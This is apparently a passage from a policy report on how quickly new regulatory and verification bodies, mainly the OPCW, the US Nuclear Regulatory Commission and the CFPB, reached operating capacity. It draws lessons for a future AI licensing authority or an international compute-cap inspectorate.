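# How fast new regulatory and verification agencies reached operating capacity, and what this implies for AI

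## What counts as operating capacity, and when to start the clock

Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence depend on a public authority that does not exist yet. Some would give a national body the power to approve or refuse a powerful AI model before a company trains or releases it. Others would have governments agree on a limit to the computing power used in training, with an international inspectorate to check compliance. Legislators can create such an authority with a signature, but its practical value depends on how soon afterward it could do its job.

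Five earlier bodies offer evidence: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Researchers have looked for models for AI regulation before, but they asked other questions. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, ranked US federal agencies on measures that included the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates and the fines they had imposed on large companies. The NRC ranked near the top. None of the measures covered how long an agency took to reach operating capacity.

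How long an agency took to become operational depends on which activity counts as operating. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty banning chemical weapons that took effect on 29 April 1997. Its inspectors started work 33 days later, on 1 June, according to John Gee, then its deputy director-general, in Arms Control Today's *The CWC at the Two-Year Mark*. But the treaty also covers civilian chemical plants, because some industrial chemicals can be used in weapons, and the first inspection of an American industrial site came only in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. That date is from *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that hosts the visits.

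The United States, not the inspectors, caused most of the delay. Washington owed the OPCW a declaration of its chemical plants by July 1997. Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules only at the end of 1999 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*). The OPCW had scheduled American industry inspections for 1999 and had to move some of them to other countries, whose governments resented it. American military sites had been open to inspectors almost from the start. Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, counted 35 US military or government-related facilities that received inspectors in the first year.

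### Five milestones

Comparing one body with another is easier with "operational" split into five parts.

| Milestone | What it marks | What shows that a body has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | Signature of the law that creates or empowers the body, or entry into force of the treaty behind it | The statute or the treaty record |
| Opening date | The day the body takes legal responsibility for its task | A date in the law, or an order transferring powers |
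| First action | The first licence, inspection, examination or order the body completes under its new powers | The dated document itself |
| Full coverage | The point at which the body checks every firm, site or state in its remit at the rate its rules require | Counts of checks, set against a list of everything in the remit |
| Tested effectiveness | Evidence on whether the body detects or prevents what its founders meant it to stop | Covert tests, audits, accidents, violations that came to light |

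Ramp-up time is the time from the founding date to one of the later milestones, and the figure means little unless the milestone is stated. For example, the OPCW's ramp-up time to first action was about a month.

The founding and opening dates are set by law, and anyone can look them up. For the OPCW they fell on the same day, but legislators can also set them months apart, so that a new agency has time to hire people and write rules before it has any responsibilities.

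A body's first action is nearly as easy to date, but it is easy to read too much into it. A completed inspection shows that the body has an inspector, a procedure and a site to inspect. New bodies often have some choice over their first case, and a sensible director will pick one that is likely to go well.

Full coverage is harder to establish because it requires knowing both how much the body has checked and how much it should be checking. In May 1999 Gee cited initial inspections at just over 100 of roughly 120 declared plants in Schedule 2, the treaty's middle category of risk, with nearly a year of the three-year target left. But the 120 included only plants that governments had declared. About a quarter of member states had not yet made their initial declarations, and the United States had declared none of its industry. Gee thought most of the countries that had yet to make a declaration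 had little or nothing to declare. If he was right, the American gap mattered more than all the others together. The missing declarations came in slowly, and in early 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the share of members with an initial declaration at 85%.

A body can go years without any evidence of whether it is effective. Inspection counts help little, since an inspector who finds nothing may have visited a clean plant or missed a violation. Better evidence comes from deliberate tests, as when auditors send a tester through an airport checkpoint with a fake weapon, or from an accident that the body should have prevented. The OPCW's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which one member can demand of another with no right of refusal. No member requested one in the first two years. Gee was not surprised, because he thought that access to each other's declarations had settled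 many of the members' doubts. He also remarked that a country with gaps in its own declaration would hesitate to challenge another. If that is why no member requested an inspection, the lack of challenges is no evidence that members were complying.

### Lead time and inherited capacity

The figure of 33 days also leaves out lead time, the preparatory work done before the founding date (here April 1997), such as drafting rules or training inspectors. For an international organisation, a preparatory commission often does this work. It is a temporary body that builds the organisation before its treaty enters into force. The OPCW's preparatory commission had a provisional secretariat, and Gee had run its verification division since April 1993. The inspectors took a five-month training course before they joined. If the clock starts in April 1993, the first inspection took just over four years.

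Both counts are correct, but they suit different planners. If a government expects several years between signing a treaty and its entry into force, and funds preparation during that time, it can reasonably hope for a first inspection within weeks of entry into force. A government that wants an inspectorate quickly but has no trained staff or written procedures should use the longer figure.

Inherited capacity is the staff, rules, records and methods that a new body takes over from an older one. It is common. *Paths to an AI Agency*, Kelly's project for a 2023 course on AI governance, reviews the origins of several US agencies and finds that lawmakers tend to assemble them from existing government units. Such an agency might issue a licence in its first week, but that licence would mostly be the work of its predecessor. A country that copied the law but had no predecessor agency to draw on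 would wait much longer for its first licence.

Even a small organisation with borrowed help can take months to become fully operational. New Zealand legally established its Ministry for Regulation on 1 March 2024. It is a policy ministry, so it did not have to prepare to inspect reactors or test AI models. The Treasury had already drafted a Cabinet paper for its main bill, and other agencies lent it staff. Still, the Public Service Commission's *Establishment of the Ministry for Regulation* had cautioned that the ministry would need "a number of months" to recruit staff and work in all areas. Nearly eight months after the legal start, the ministry's *Our progress continues* (2024) reported that the initial establishment phase was only then ending, with recruitment under way towards about 90 full-time staff.

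### Licensing, supervision and verification

A licensing body decides whether an activity may begin. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI, uses the term "approval regulation" for rules under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has agreed, based on experiments, that it is safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft designs this way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for medicines. The NRC is also a licensing body, since nobody may operate a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States without its licence.

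A supervisor examines firms that are already in business. The Federal Reserve's *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities* distinguishes regulation in the narrow sense, which means setting the rules, from supervision, which is the monitoring, inspecting and examining that follows. Examiners check whether a bank follows the rules, and they also judge how well it manages the risks it takes, because no set of rules covers every risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*, they use what they learn from monitoring to decide what the next examination should cover. The CFPB is a supervisor in this sense for consumer protection law, though it also writes rules.

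A verification body checks what states declare about themselves. The OPCW does this for chemicals and the IAEA for nuclear material. The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, use accounting and inspections to verify that a state is not diverting the material to weapons. Neither organisation can fine a company or close a plant, and both need the host government's cooperation to enter a site.

The TSA fits none of these descriptions well. It oversees airlines and airports, but it is best known for screening passengers and bags with its own employees. In a loose sense it approves or rejects each passenger before boarding, but each decision takes only minutes and the TSA must make an enormous number of them. Its start-up is therefore mainly evidence about recruiting and training a large workforce quickly.

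Who suffers from a slow start depends on the type of body. If a supervisor is late, firms carry on unexamined. If a verification body is late, governments fall back on press reports and intelligence estimates, which Gee said was all they had about each other's chemical weapons before the declarations came in. If a licensing body is late, lawmakers face a worse choice, because they must either make everyone wait until it is ready or let everyone proceed without a license. American drug law has lengthened the wait. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 act gave the FDA 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and amendments in 1962 raised this to 180. Today the agency's reviewers take six to ten months over an application. A new licensing body working at a similar pace would need that long for its first decision even if it had staff and rules on the day it opened.

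### What an AI licence would require

An AI licensing body is a government authority that either must approve the training or release of certain AI models, or licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private firms that assess AI developers' safety measures. Congress has a bill of each kind before it. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes one that would bar deployment until a model meets safety criteria, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes one that would license auditors.

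An early statement of the idea, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and discussed the stage at which a licence should apply. Licensing at release is closer to what other industries do. But thieves can take a model before release, and companies often use new models internally or try them on a small scale first, so the paper also made a case for licensing at the development stage. It did not settle whether to license the activity or the company.

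*Certified Safe* works out the steps in most detail, taking the FAA's process for new aircraft as its template:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for a training authorisation. It submits a timeline and an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. While training runs under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
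3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states the legal conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

So the authority needs people who can judge a forecast of a model's abilities, watch a training run, and tell a sound experiment from a weak one. The second and third steps look hardest to staff, because the list of requirements and reliable experiments to demonstrate them are both among the unsolved problems listed in the proposal. More money for hiring would not fix that. An AI certifier would have to help invent its own standards, because it has nothing like the decades of airworthiness standards that an aircraft certifier can draw on.

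*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing regulation gradually. Companies would at first only notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case like those for nuclear plants, and eventually the regulator might have to approve a run in advance. The date of the regulator's first action would then be a poor measure of its operating capacity, since a small office can receive notifications long before it has staff who can judge a safety case.

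### What a compute cap would require

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of computing operations used to train an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of an international cap. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. Because of the middle band, the authority would have to license medium-sized runs as well as verify compliance with the other rules.

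Nobody can count a computer's operations from across a border, so the authority would have to control the specialised chips that perform them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: making sure that chips in monitored sites do nothing forbidden, following every new chip from the factory into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

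Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two tasks feasible with known methods. Inspectors at monitored sites would have continuing access to the chips, aided by cameras and power measurements, and could cut the electricity if doubts remained. New chips come from very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced ones, and three firms supply the high-speed memory they need. But Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Such obstacles kept the OPCW out of American chemical plants for three years.

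The hard part would be finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and it could trace far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could presumably locate more. But satellites reliably find only data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while Scher and colleagues would forbid any concentration above the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The authority would have to use sales records, power data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find sites between those two sizes, which differ by a factor of about 600.

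Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the tracking of new chips works, the authority needs to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. That helps in the long run, but it puts the heaviest searching in the authority's first months, when its staff have the least practice. The limit on computation may also change. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA that could lower the limit as better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained with less computation. Each reduction would bring smaller sites into the agency's remit, so an agency that had reached full coverage would have to reach it again.

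## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after 1974

The NRC was better placed than almost any other new licensing body to be fully operational on its opening day. It took over a working regulator's staff, rules and pending cases, and had 100 days' notice under the law. Yet four years after it opened, a reactor it had licensed partly melted down, following a sequence of errors that NRC staff had already seen at another plant.

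### What the old agency left behind

The NRC's predecessor was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that this law gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC soon set up a regulatory staff, which quickly drafted rules on radiation limits, the handling of nuclear fuel, and the qualifications of reactor operators.

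The 1954 law also set up a two-step licensing procedure, which the NRC later took over. A utility first applied for a construction permit. The regulatory staff reviewed the site, the specifications and the safety features, as did a separate panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. When the plant was finished, the utility applied for a licence to load fuel and operate. The construction permit required only enough technical data to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, not final data. AEC officials knew that letting building start with safety problems unresolved was questionable. They saw no alternative if nuclear power was to grow quickly, because reactor designs were too new and too varied for universal standards.

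The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power soon interfered with its job of protecting the public. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, and the AEC granted the construction permit even though its own expert panel had reservations. The agency drew more critics in the 1960s. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

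So in one sense the NRC's lead time was 20 years, during which the AEC developed the staff, rulebook and habits that the new agency inherited. Wellock (2015), in *NRC Celebrates A Milestone*, calls this a mixed legacy: the AEC's approach to reactor safety is still in use, but the NRC had to prove that it would be independent of the industry.

### Splitting the agency in 100 days

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Act abolished the AEC and divided its work between the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took the weapons programme, the laboratories and the promotion of nuclear power. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The five NRC commissioners took their oaths four days later. Their chairman, William Anders, had sat on the AEC since 1973.

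Accounts usually say that about 1,970 regulatory staff moved from the AEC to the NRC and 6,320 people went to ERDA. A report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, preserved in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 994* (1975), gives a lower figure of 1,815 NRC staff on 10 February, including 183 from the AEC's development side. The higher figure may count posts rather than people. On either count, nearly everyone at the NRC in its first month had just come from the AEC.

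The reviewers and inspectors could carry on with the cases on their desks. The difficulty lay in everything the regulatory staff had shared with the rest of the AEC. Its congressional relations office went to ERDA, and so did its basic financial management. The NRC asked Congress for 205 more posts, and only 57 of them were for new duties under the act, such as stronger protection of nuclear material against theft. The other 148 were the cost of being a separate agency:

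| Function | Posts requested |
|---|---|
| Housekeeping (library, mail, buildings, communications) | 50 |
| Financial management | 35 |
| Legal, public information, congressional and other liaison | 32 |
| Organisation and personnel | 17 |
| Contracting | 8 |
| Security | 4 |
| Management information | 2 |

That is about 8% on top of the staff it already had, and none of those people would review a reactor.

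Funding the NRC took longer than splitting it from the AEC. The NRC's request went to the government's budget office in November 1974, a month after the founding date, and to Congress on 3 February. The bill reached President Ford only in late April, with about ten weeks of the financial year left. It authorised $50.2 million, on top of $90.8 million transferred from the AEC, but most of the new money was for replacing or refunding fees, not for growth. The AEC had kept the fees it collected and spent them on its own work. The NRC proposed to pay its fees into the Treasury instead, partly because it seemed wrong for a regulator to depend on payments from the companies it regulated, so it needed $32.8 million to replace them. Another $9.5 million was for refunding fees that the AEC had overcharged. The remaining $7.9 million was for the costs of setting up a separate agency.

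The agency's leadership was also unsettled. When NRC officials testified before the Joint Committee on 20 February, the executive director, controller, general counsel and head of reactor regulation were all serving in an acting capacity. In August 1975 Congress legislated again on the commissioners' role and authority, and three commissioners had reservations about the bill, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 1716* (1975). Anders left in April 1976, after 15 months.

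The NRC opened without a chosen headquarters site, and this problem lasted far longer than the vacancies did. *Proposed Interim Consolidation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), found the headquarters still spread over eight buildings in four places in Washington and its Maryland suburbs. This was in September 1980, almost six years after the agency's founding.

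*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the split, traces the difficulties of carrying out the act into the early 1980s. By then the Department of Energy had absorbed ERDA, and both it and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them. Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that a main aim of the book was to explain how the new agencies got through "a series of related crises". On that view, the agencies needed most of a decade to settle in, even though the transfer took only 100 days.

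### The first year's work

None of this stopped the regulatory work. The NRC was less than two weeks old when inspections at several plants found hairline cracks in the pipes of safety systems. The commissioners ordered 23 reactors with similar pipes to be inspected within 20 days. Those inspections found no more cracks, but some appeared later in the year, and the NRC responded with more frequent checks and stricter standards for detecting leaks. The order is the earliest substantial action described in the NRC's *Annual Report 1975*, and the agency could issue it so soon because it started with engineers already on staff.

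At the end of June the NRC had 2,006 staff, only 50 short of its target even though its funding had come late. By the end of December it had 2,199, 21% more than in February. It was administering about 11,000 licences, held by more than 9,000 companies, hospitals, individuals and others. Fifty-six of the licences were for power reactors, and the AEC had issued nearly all of those. Another 142 reactors were under construction or far enough into planning for the NRC to be reviewing them.

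During 1975 the NRC also:

- issued more than 70 new or revised guides on how to meet its requirements
- put into force a set of detailed instructions for its own reviewers, the Standard Review Plans
- approved three preliminary designs for standardised plants
- let work begin on the sites of 19 proposed reactors before their safety reviews were complete.

Much of the agency's effort was going into speeding up licensing. A "limited work authorisation" let a utility start preparing a site at its own risk once the NRC had finished the environmental review and held public hearings. This allowed construction to begin seven months earlier on average. The NRC also planned to cut the time it took to decide on an authorisation from about 20 months to 16, and in May it sent Congress a bill to shorten licensing further.

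The NRC's output was impressive for eleven months, but nearly all of this record measures how much paperwork the agency processed and how fast, and it contains little evidence about whether the reactors were safe.

### A fire in the ninth week

On 22 March 1975, 62 days after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal while using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours, according to the NRC's summary of its first 50 years. It destroyed cables serving several safety systems, including much of the emergency cooling for one of the reactors. Operators kept the core covered with water using pumps not meant for that purpose.

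The AEC had licensed the plant and approved its cable layout, so the fire is a fairer test of the NRC's response than of its licensing. The new agency sent investigators and ordered follow-up inspections at every operating power reactor in the country, which again required trained inspectors. It then appointed a review group to examine its own procedures as well as the industry's.

Turning the lessons into binding requirements took much longer. The NRC issued guidance on fire protection in 1976 and spent the following years working through it with utilities plant by plant. It issued a binding fire rule for existing plants in November 1980, five years and eight months after the fire. Some of that time went on real engineering disputes, because rerouting cables in a finished plant is expensive and the plants differed widely. But the NRC took years to change what it required of owners, even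 though it could order them within weeks to look for a known defect, as it did with the cracked pipes.

### Inspectors who lived near the plant

The NRC also came to think that its inherited method of inspection was inadequate. Its inspectors worked from five regional offices, in or near Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco, and travelled to the plants. According to *Revised inspection program for nuclear power plants*, the Commission decided to change this system in June 1977. The main change was to station "resident" inspectors at the plants to watch daily operations. The first took up their posts in 1978.

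Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, did not yet have a resident inspector when its accident began in March 1979. The first NRC inspectors arrived about six hours later from the regional office near Philadelphia.

### Three Mile Island as a test of the regulator

The AEC issued the construction permit for the plant's second reactor in 1969, but the NRC issued the operating licence in February 1978. The accident therefore tested the NRC's own work in a way that Browns Ferry had not.

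Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as designed, but it then stuck open and cooling water drained out. An indicator in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators, who thought there was too much water in the system, cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held and there was no major release of dangerous radiation, for which the regulators who had required such buildings deserve some credit. But the NRC had expected a serious accident to start with a large failure, such as the sudden break of a main pipe, and had paid much less attention to small failures that operators might make worse.

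It had also had a warning. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. Little harm was done because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes. NRC staff investigated. People at the manufacturer and within the NRC saw how dangerous the operators' mistake could be at full power, but 18 months later nobody had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

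Two inquiries examined the regulator as well as the plant. President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported in October 1979. The NRC commissioned the other inquiry from a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who reported in January 1980. Kemeny's commission found the NRC so absorbed in licensing new plants that it gave too little attention to the safety of those already running. It also found that the NRC had no systematic way of learning from operating experience, which is why the news from Davis-Besse had led to no action. The commissioners were remote from their staff, it found, and nobody was clearly in charge. It recommended replacing all five commissioners with a single administrator. Rogovin's team was similarly harsh and thought the agency had barely any management.

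In 1975 the NRC's staff worked to speed up licences and did it well, but the agency had better information about risk than it used. That year it published a three-year study of reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated the probability of different chains of failures. Its results suggested that small leaks and human error were larger sources of risk than the big pipe breaks on which reviewers concentrated. The NRC wrote that such methods might help it direct inspections to where they were most useful, and it began planning how to use them. Four years later, the methods had changed little in ordinary licensing and inspection.

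In an audit of licensing, *Need for Additional Improvements*, GAO criticized how the NRC evaluated data to update its requirements and how it guided and trained its reviewers. Almost 97% of the reviewers nevertheless believed that plant designs were either adequate or more cautious than necessary. They may have been right, but the larger problem at Three Mile Island was what people did when a small part failed, and reviewers could learn little about that from studying designs.

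### The pause and the repairs

After the accident the NRC stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out new requirements. The pause for fuel loading and low-power testing ended in February 1980, after eleven months. The first full-power licence went to the second reactor at North Anna, Virginia, in August 1980, 17 months after the accident. Most reactors that already had licences kept running, but those of the same make as the damaged one closed for modifications. Lawmakers face a similar choice when a licensing body is late: whether companies must wait or may operate until the requirements are ready. In this case the regulator was already five years old, and it faced the choice because it had lost confidence in its own standards.

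The repairs came in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1979 | A new office to collect and analyse operating data from all plants |
| May 1980 | The TMI Action Plan, a long programme of changes for plants and for the NRC itself |
| August 1980 | Stricter rules for emergency planning around plants |
| October 1980 | Reorganization Plan No. 1 takes effect, giving the chairman more power over the staff |
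| Early 1980s | Resident inspectors spread to all operating sites |

Carter kept the five commissioners, against Kemeny's advice, but replaced the chairman and strengthened the chairman's office. Some of the reforms addressed work left unfinished in 1975. *Task V.G* of the NRC's action plan called on the commissioners to "break the impasse" over a single headquarters, partly because the agency needed space for equipment to monitor emergencies at distant plants.

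### Ready on the first day, or after the accident?

One can read this history as showing that the NRC succeeded early because it inherited its capacity. It issued an important order within weeks, had inspectors to send to Browns Ferry in its third month, and took over thousands of licences from its predecessor without a break. It had administrative troubles, but as far as the record shows, they did not stop any reviews. On this reading, Three Mile Island was a failure of a mature regulatory system and had little to do with how recently the NRC had been created.

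The opposite reading is that the NRC became an effective safety regulator only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (TMI). Peter Bradford, a commissioner at the time, said in The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* that in nuclear regulation there is "very much a before-TMI and then there's after-TMI". The new office for operating data supports his view, because it suggests that the NRC had lacked a basic ability to learn from its own incident reports.

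The first reading is right about licensing and the second is right about safety. The NRC could do whatever the AEC's staff already knew how to do from its opening day, but after four years of independence it still lacked the abilities the AEC had never developed. It would therefore be misleading to say that the NRC simply needed five or six years to mature. Nothing suggests that its handling of operating experience was improving quickly before March 1979, and without an accident the weakness might have lasted much longer. The best counterexample is the NRC's decision to use resident inspectors, which it made nearly two years before it had to. It is doubtful that a resident inspector would have made a difference at Three Mile Island, however, since trained operators misread the same instruments for two hours.

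The repairs did not fix the NRC permanently. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace attempts to reform the agency from 1979 to the present and describe a crisis in the 1990s that they call a "near-death experience". Later efforts have aimed mainly to make the agency faster.

The NRC's five milestones therefore fall on very different dates. Full coverage is the hardest to date. Inspectors visited plants from the day the agency opened, but this does not prove that every licensee received every inspection it should have. The date below therefore uses the standard the NRC set itself in 1977, a resident inspector at each operating site.

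| Milestone | Date for the NRC | Time from founding date |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 11 October 1974 | – |
| Opening date | 19 January 1975 | 100 days |
| First action | Order to inspect pipes at 23 reactors, about the start of February 1975 | About 16 weeks |
| Full coverage | Early 1980s for reactors | At least 5 years |
| Tested effectiveness | Browns Ferry, 22 March 1975: quick response, slow rulemaking | 5 months |
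| | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979: failed to act on a known warning | 4 years and 5 months |

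## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after 2010

The CFPB had a year between its founding date and its opening, more than three times as long as the NRC. It needed the time because it inherited much less than the NRC did. Most of its staff were new hires, and part of its job, examining lenders that are not banks, was new to the federal government. It opened on schedule, but for its first five and a half months it had no director and so could not legally use its new powers. Its most important mortgage rule did not bind lenders until January 2014, almost three and a half years after the founding date.

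### Old powers and new ones

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the CFPB, on 21 July 2010. Until then, seven federal agencies had shared responsibility for consumer financial protection. The Congressional Research Service sets out the case against that arrangement in its legal analysis *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)*. Banking regulators could examine banks but focused mainly on keeping them solvent, and critics thought this led them to tolerate profitable practices that hurt customers. The Federal Trade Commission did focus on consumers, but its powers over payday lenders, mortgage brokers and other "nonbanks" mostly allowed it to act only after the harm was done.

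The Act gave the CFPB two sets of powers. The first came from the seven older agencies and included examining banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with consumer law. The second was new and consisted mainly of the power to examine nonbanks. This division determined what the CFPB could do in its first months.

### The start-up provisions

Congress left the CFPB's opening date to the Treasury Secretary. Under *Title 12—Banks and Banking* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary had 60 days to name a "designated transfer date", when the older agencies' powers would move to the bureau. The date had to fall between 180 days and 12 months after the law was signed. The Secretary could extend the limit to 18 months by explaining to Congress in writing why an orderly start was not possible sooner. Timothy Geithner, the Secretary, chose 21 July 2011, the latest date allowed without an extension.

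The Act gave the Treasury Secretary interim authority to run the CFPB until it had a director, as the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve described in a letter to Congress (Thorson and Coleman, 2011). Before the transfer date, the Secretary could negotiate staff transfers, set pay and send people along on other regulators' examinations of large banks. From the transfer date, he could use all the inherited powers until the Senate confirmed a director. Geithner delegated this work to Elizabeth Warren, a law professor who had long argued for such an agency, and to other Treasury officials. Warren started on 20 September 2010. Apart from an agreement on funding, Geithner did not put the delegation in writing.

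The CFPB could enforce the rules it inherited without redrafting them. Existing orders stayed in force, lawsuits continued with the CFPB as the new party, and rules that older agencies had proposed but not finished became CFPB proposals. The CFPB only had to publish a list of the rules it would enforce, which it did on its opening day.

The CFPB got its money from the Federal Reserve, without a vote in Congress. It could request what it needed up to a cap, which was 10% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses in the first year and rose to 12% by the third. Treasury officials made the first request, for $18.4 million, on 11 August 2010, three weeks after the bureau's founding. By contrast, the NRC had waited more than six months for its first funding bill to reach the President.

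The CFPB also had some lead time. In May 2010, two months before the law passed, the Treasury commissioned a study of earlier agency start-ups and mergers, and it had a plan for the CFPB by July.

### Half-staffed at the top

Six days before the transfer, the same two inspectors general published *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011). They judged the plans appropriate, but the CFPB had filled only 19 of the 35 posts at assistant-director level and four of the six above that level. It had a regional director for San Francisco but not for New York, Chicago or Washington, although all four offices were about to start supervising banks. The examination handbook was almost finished. The CFPB planned to keep its supervisory records on a computer system borrowed from one of the older agencies until it could build its own.

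Only a minority of the CFPB's early staff came from the older agencies. By 30 June the CFPB had offered transfers to 349 of their employees, of whom 172 had accepted and others had yet to reply. At the end of the year it had a little over 230 transferred staff, according to its *Semi-Annual Report of The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2012). That was less than a third of its workforce of more than 750, whereas nearly everyone at the NRC in its first month had come from its predecessor. Transferred staff were more important in supervision, where the Treasury expected over 100 of them by the end of July.

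The staff and spending figures below come from the CFPB's *FY 2013 Budget Justification*, the semi-annual report and the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Actions Taken by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. US financial years end on 30 September.

| Period | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Financial year 2011 | 663 hired by the end of the year | $123 million |
| End of December 2011 | More than 750 | – |
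| First nine months of financial year 2012 | 889 at the end of June | $247 million |
| Financial year 2012 (estimate) | 942 full-time equivalents | $356 million |
| Financial year 2013 (estimate) | 1,359 full-time equivalents | $448 million |

The CFPB had hired 663 people by September 2011, but together they had done only 178 full-time years of work, so most of them must have arrived late in the year. The agency paid outsiders to do much of what it could not yet do itself. More than half of its spending in 2011 went to outside services, and only about 40% to pay and benefits.

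Recruiting and training staff took the CFPB time even with guaranteed funding. In mid-2011 it planned to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012, but with six months to go it was about 300 short. Lack of money did not limit its growth, since its funding cap for 2012 was about $548 million, far above what it expected to spend.

### Five and a half months without a director

The Treasury's interim authority covered only the part of the Act that transferred old powers. The new powers were in other parts, and the inspectors general concluded that the Secretary could not generally use them. Without a director, the CFPB could not:

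- examine nonbanks, or write the rules to decide which ones it would examine
- use its new authority to ban unfair, deceptive or abusive practices
- write new rules under the Act on how firms must disclose the features of their products.

The gap in supervision of nonbanks mattered most. Until a director took office, the CFPB could examine a large bank's mortgage business but not an independent mortgage company selling the same loans. There were thousands of nonbank firms, and they made almost 2 million new mortgages in 2010. The CFPB also estimated that nearly 20 million people used payday loans.

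The director's post was vacant for political reasons. Many Republicans wanted a commission instead of a single director, and in July 2011 the House passed a bill to create one. In December, Senate Republicans blocked a vote on Richard Cordray, Obama's nominee. Obama appointed him on 4 January 2012, using the President's power to fill posts without a Senate vote during a recess. The next day the CFPB launched its programme for examining nonbanks.

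The speed of the launch shows that staff had prepared during the vacancy. They had asked for public comments in June 2011 on which nonbanks to cover, and they were training examiners to handle both banks and nonbanks. This suggests the vacancy was the last obstacle. But the programme might not have started on 21 July 2011 even with a director in place, since the first version of the examination manual came out only on 13 October. If examiners needed the manual first, the vacancy delayed the programme by about three months rather than five and a half.

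The CFPB also launched without its full powers. It could immediately examine mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. In most other markets, such as debt collection and credit reporting, it first had to write a rule defining the "larger participants" it would supervise, and it had not yet proposed one.

Cordray's recess appointment was legally doubtful from the start, because the Senate had been holding brief "pro forma" sessions every few days and Republicans argued that it was not in recess. *New CFPB Director's First Act*, a client note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, observed that the CFPB was proceeding as if the appointment were valid. The Senate confirmed Cordray on 16 July 2013, and the next month he formally ratified the actions he had taken as a recess appointee. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that three appointments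 Obama had made to the National Labor Relations Board on the same day as Cordray's were invalid.

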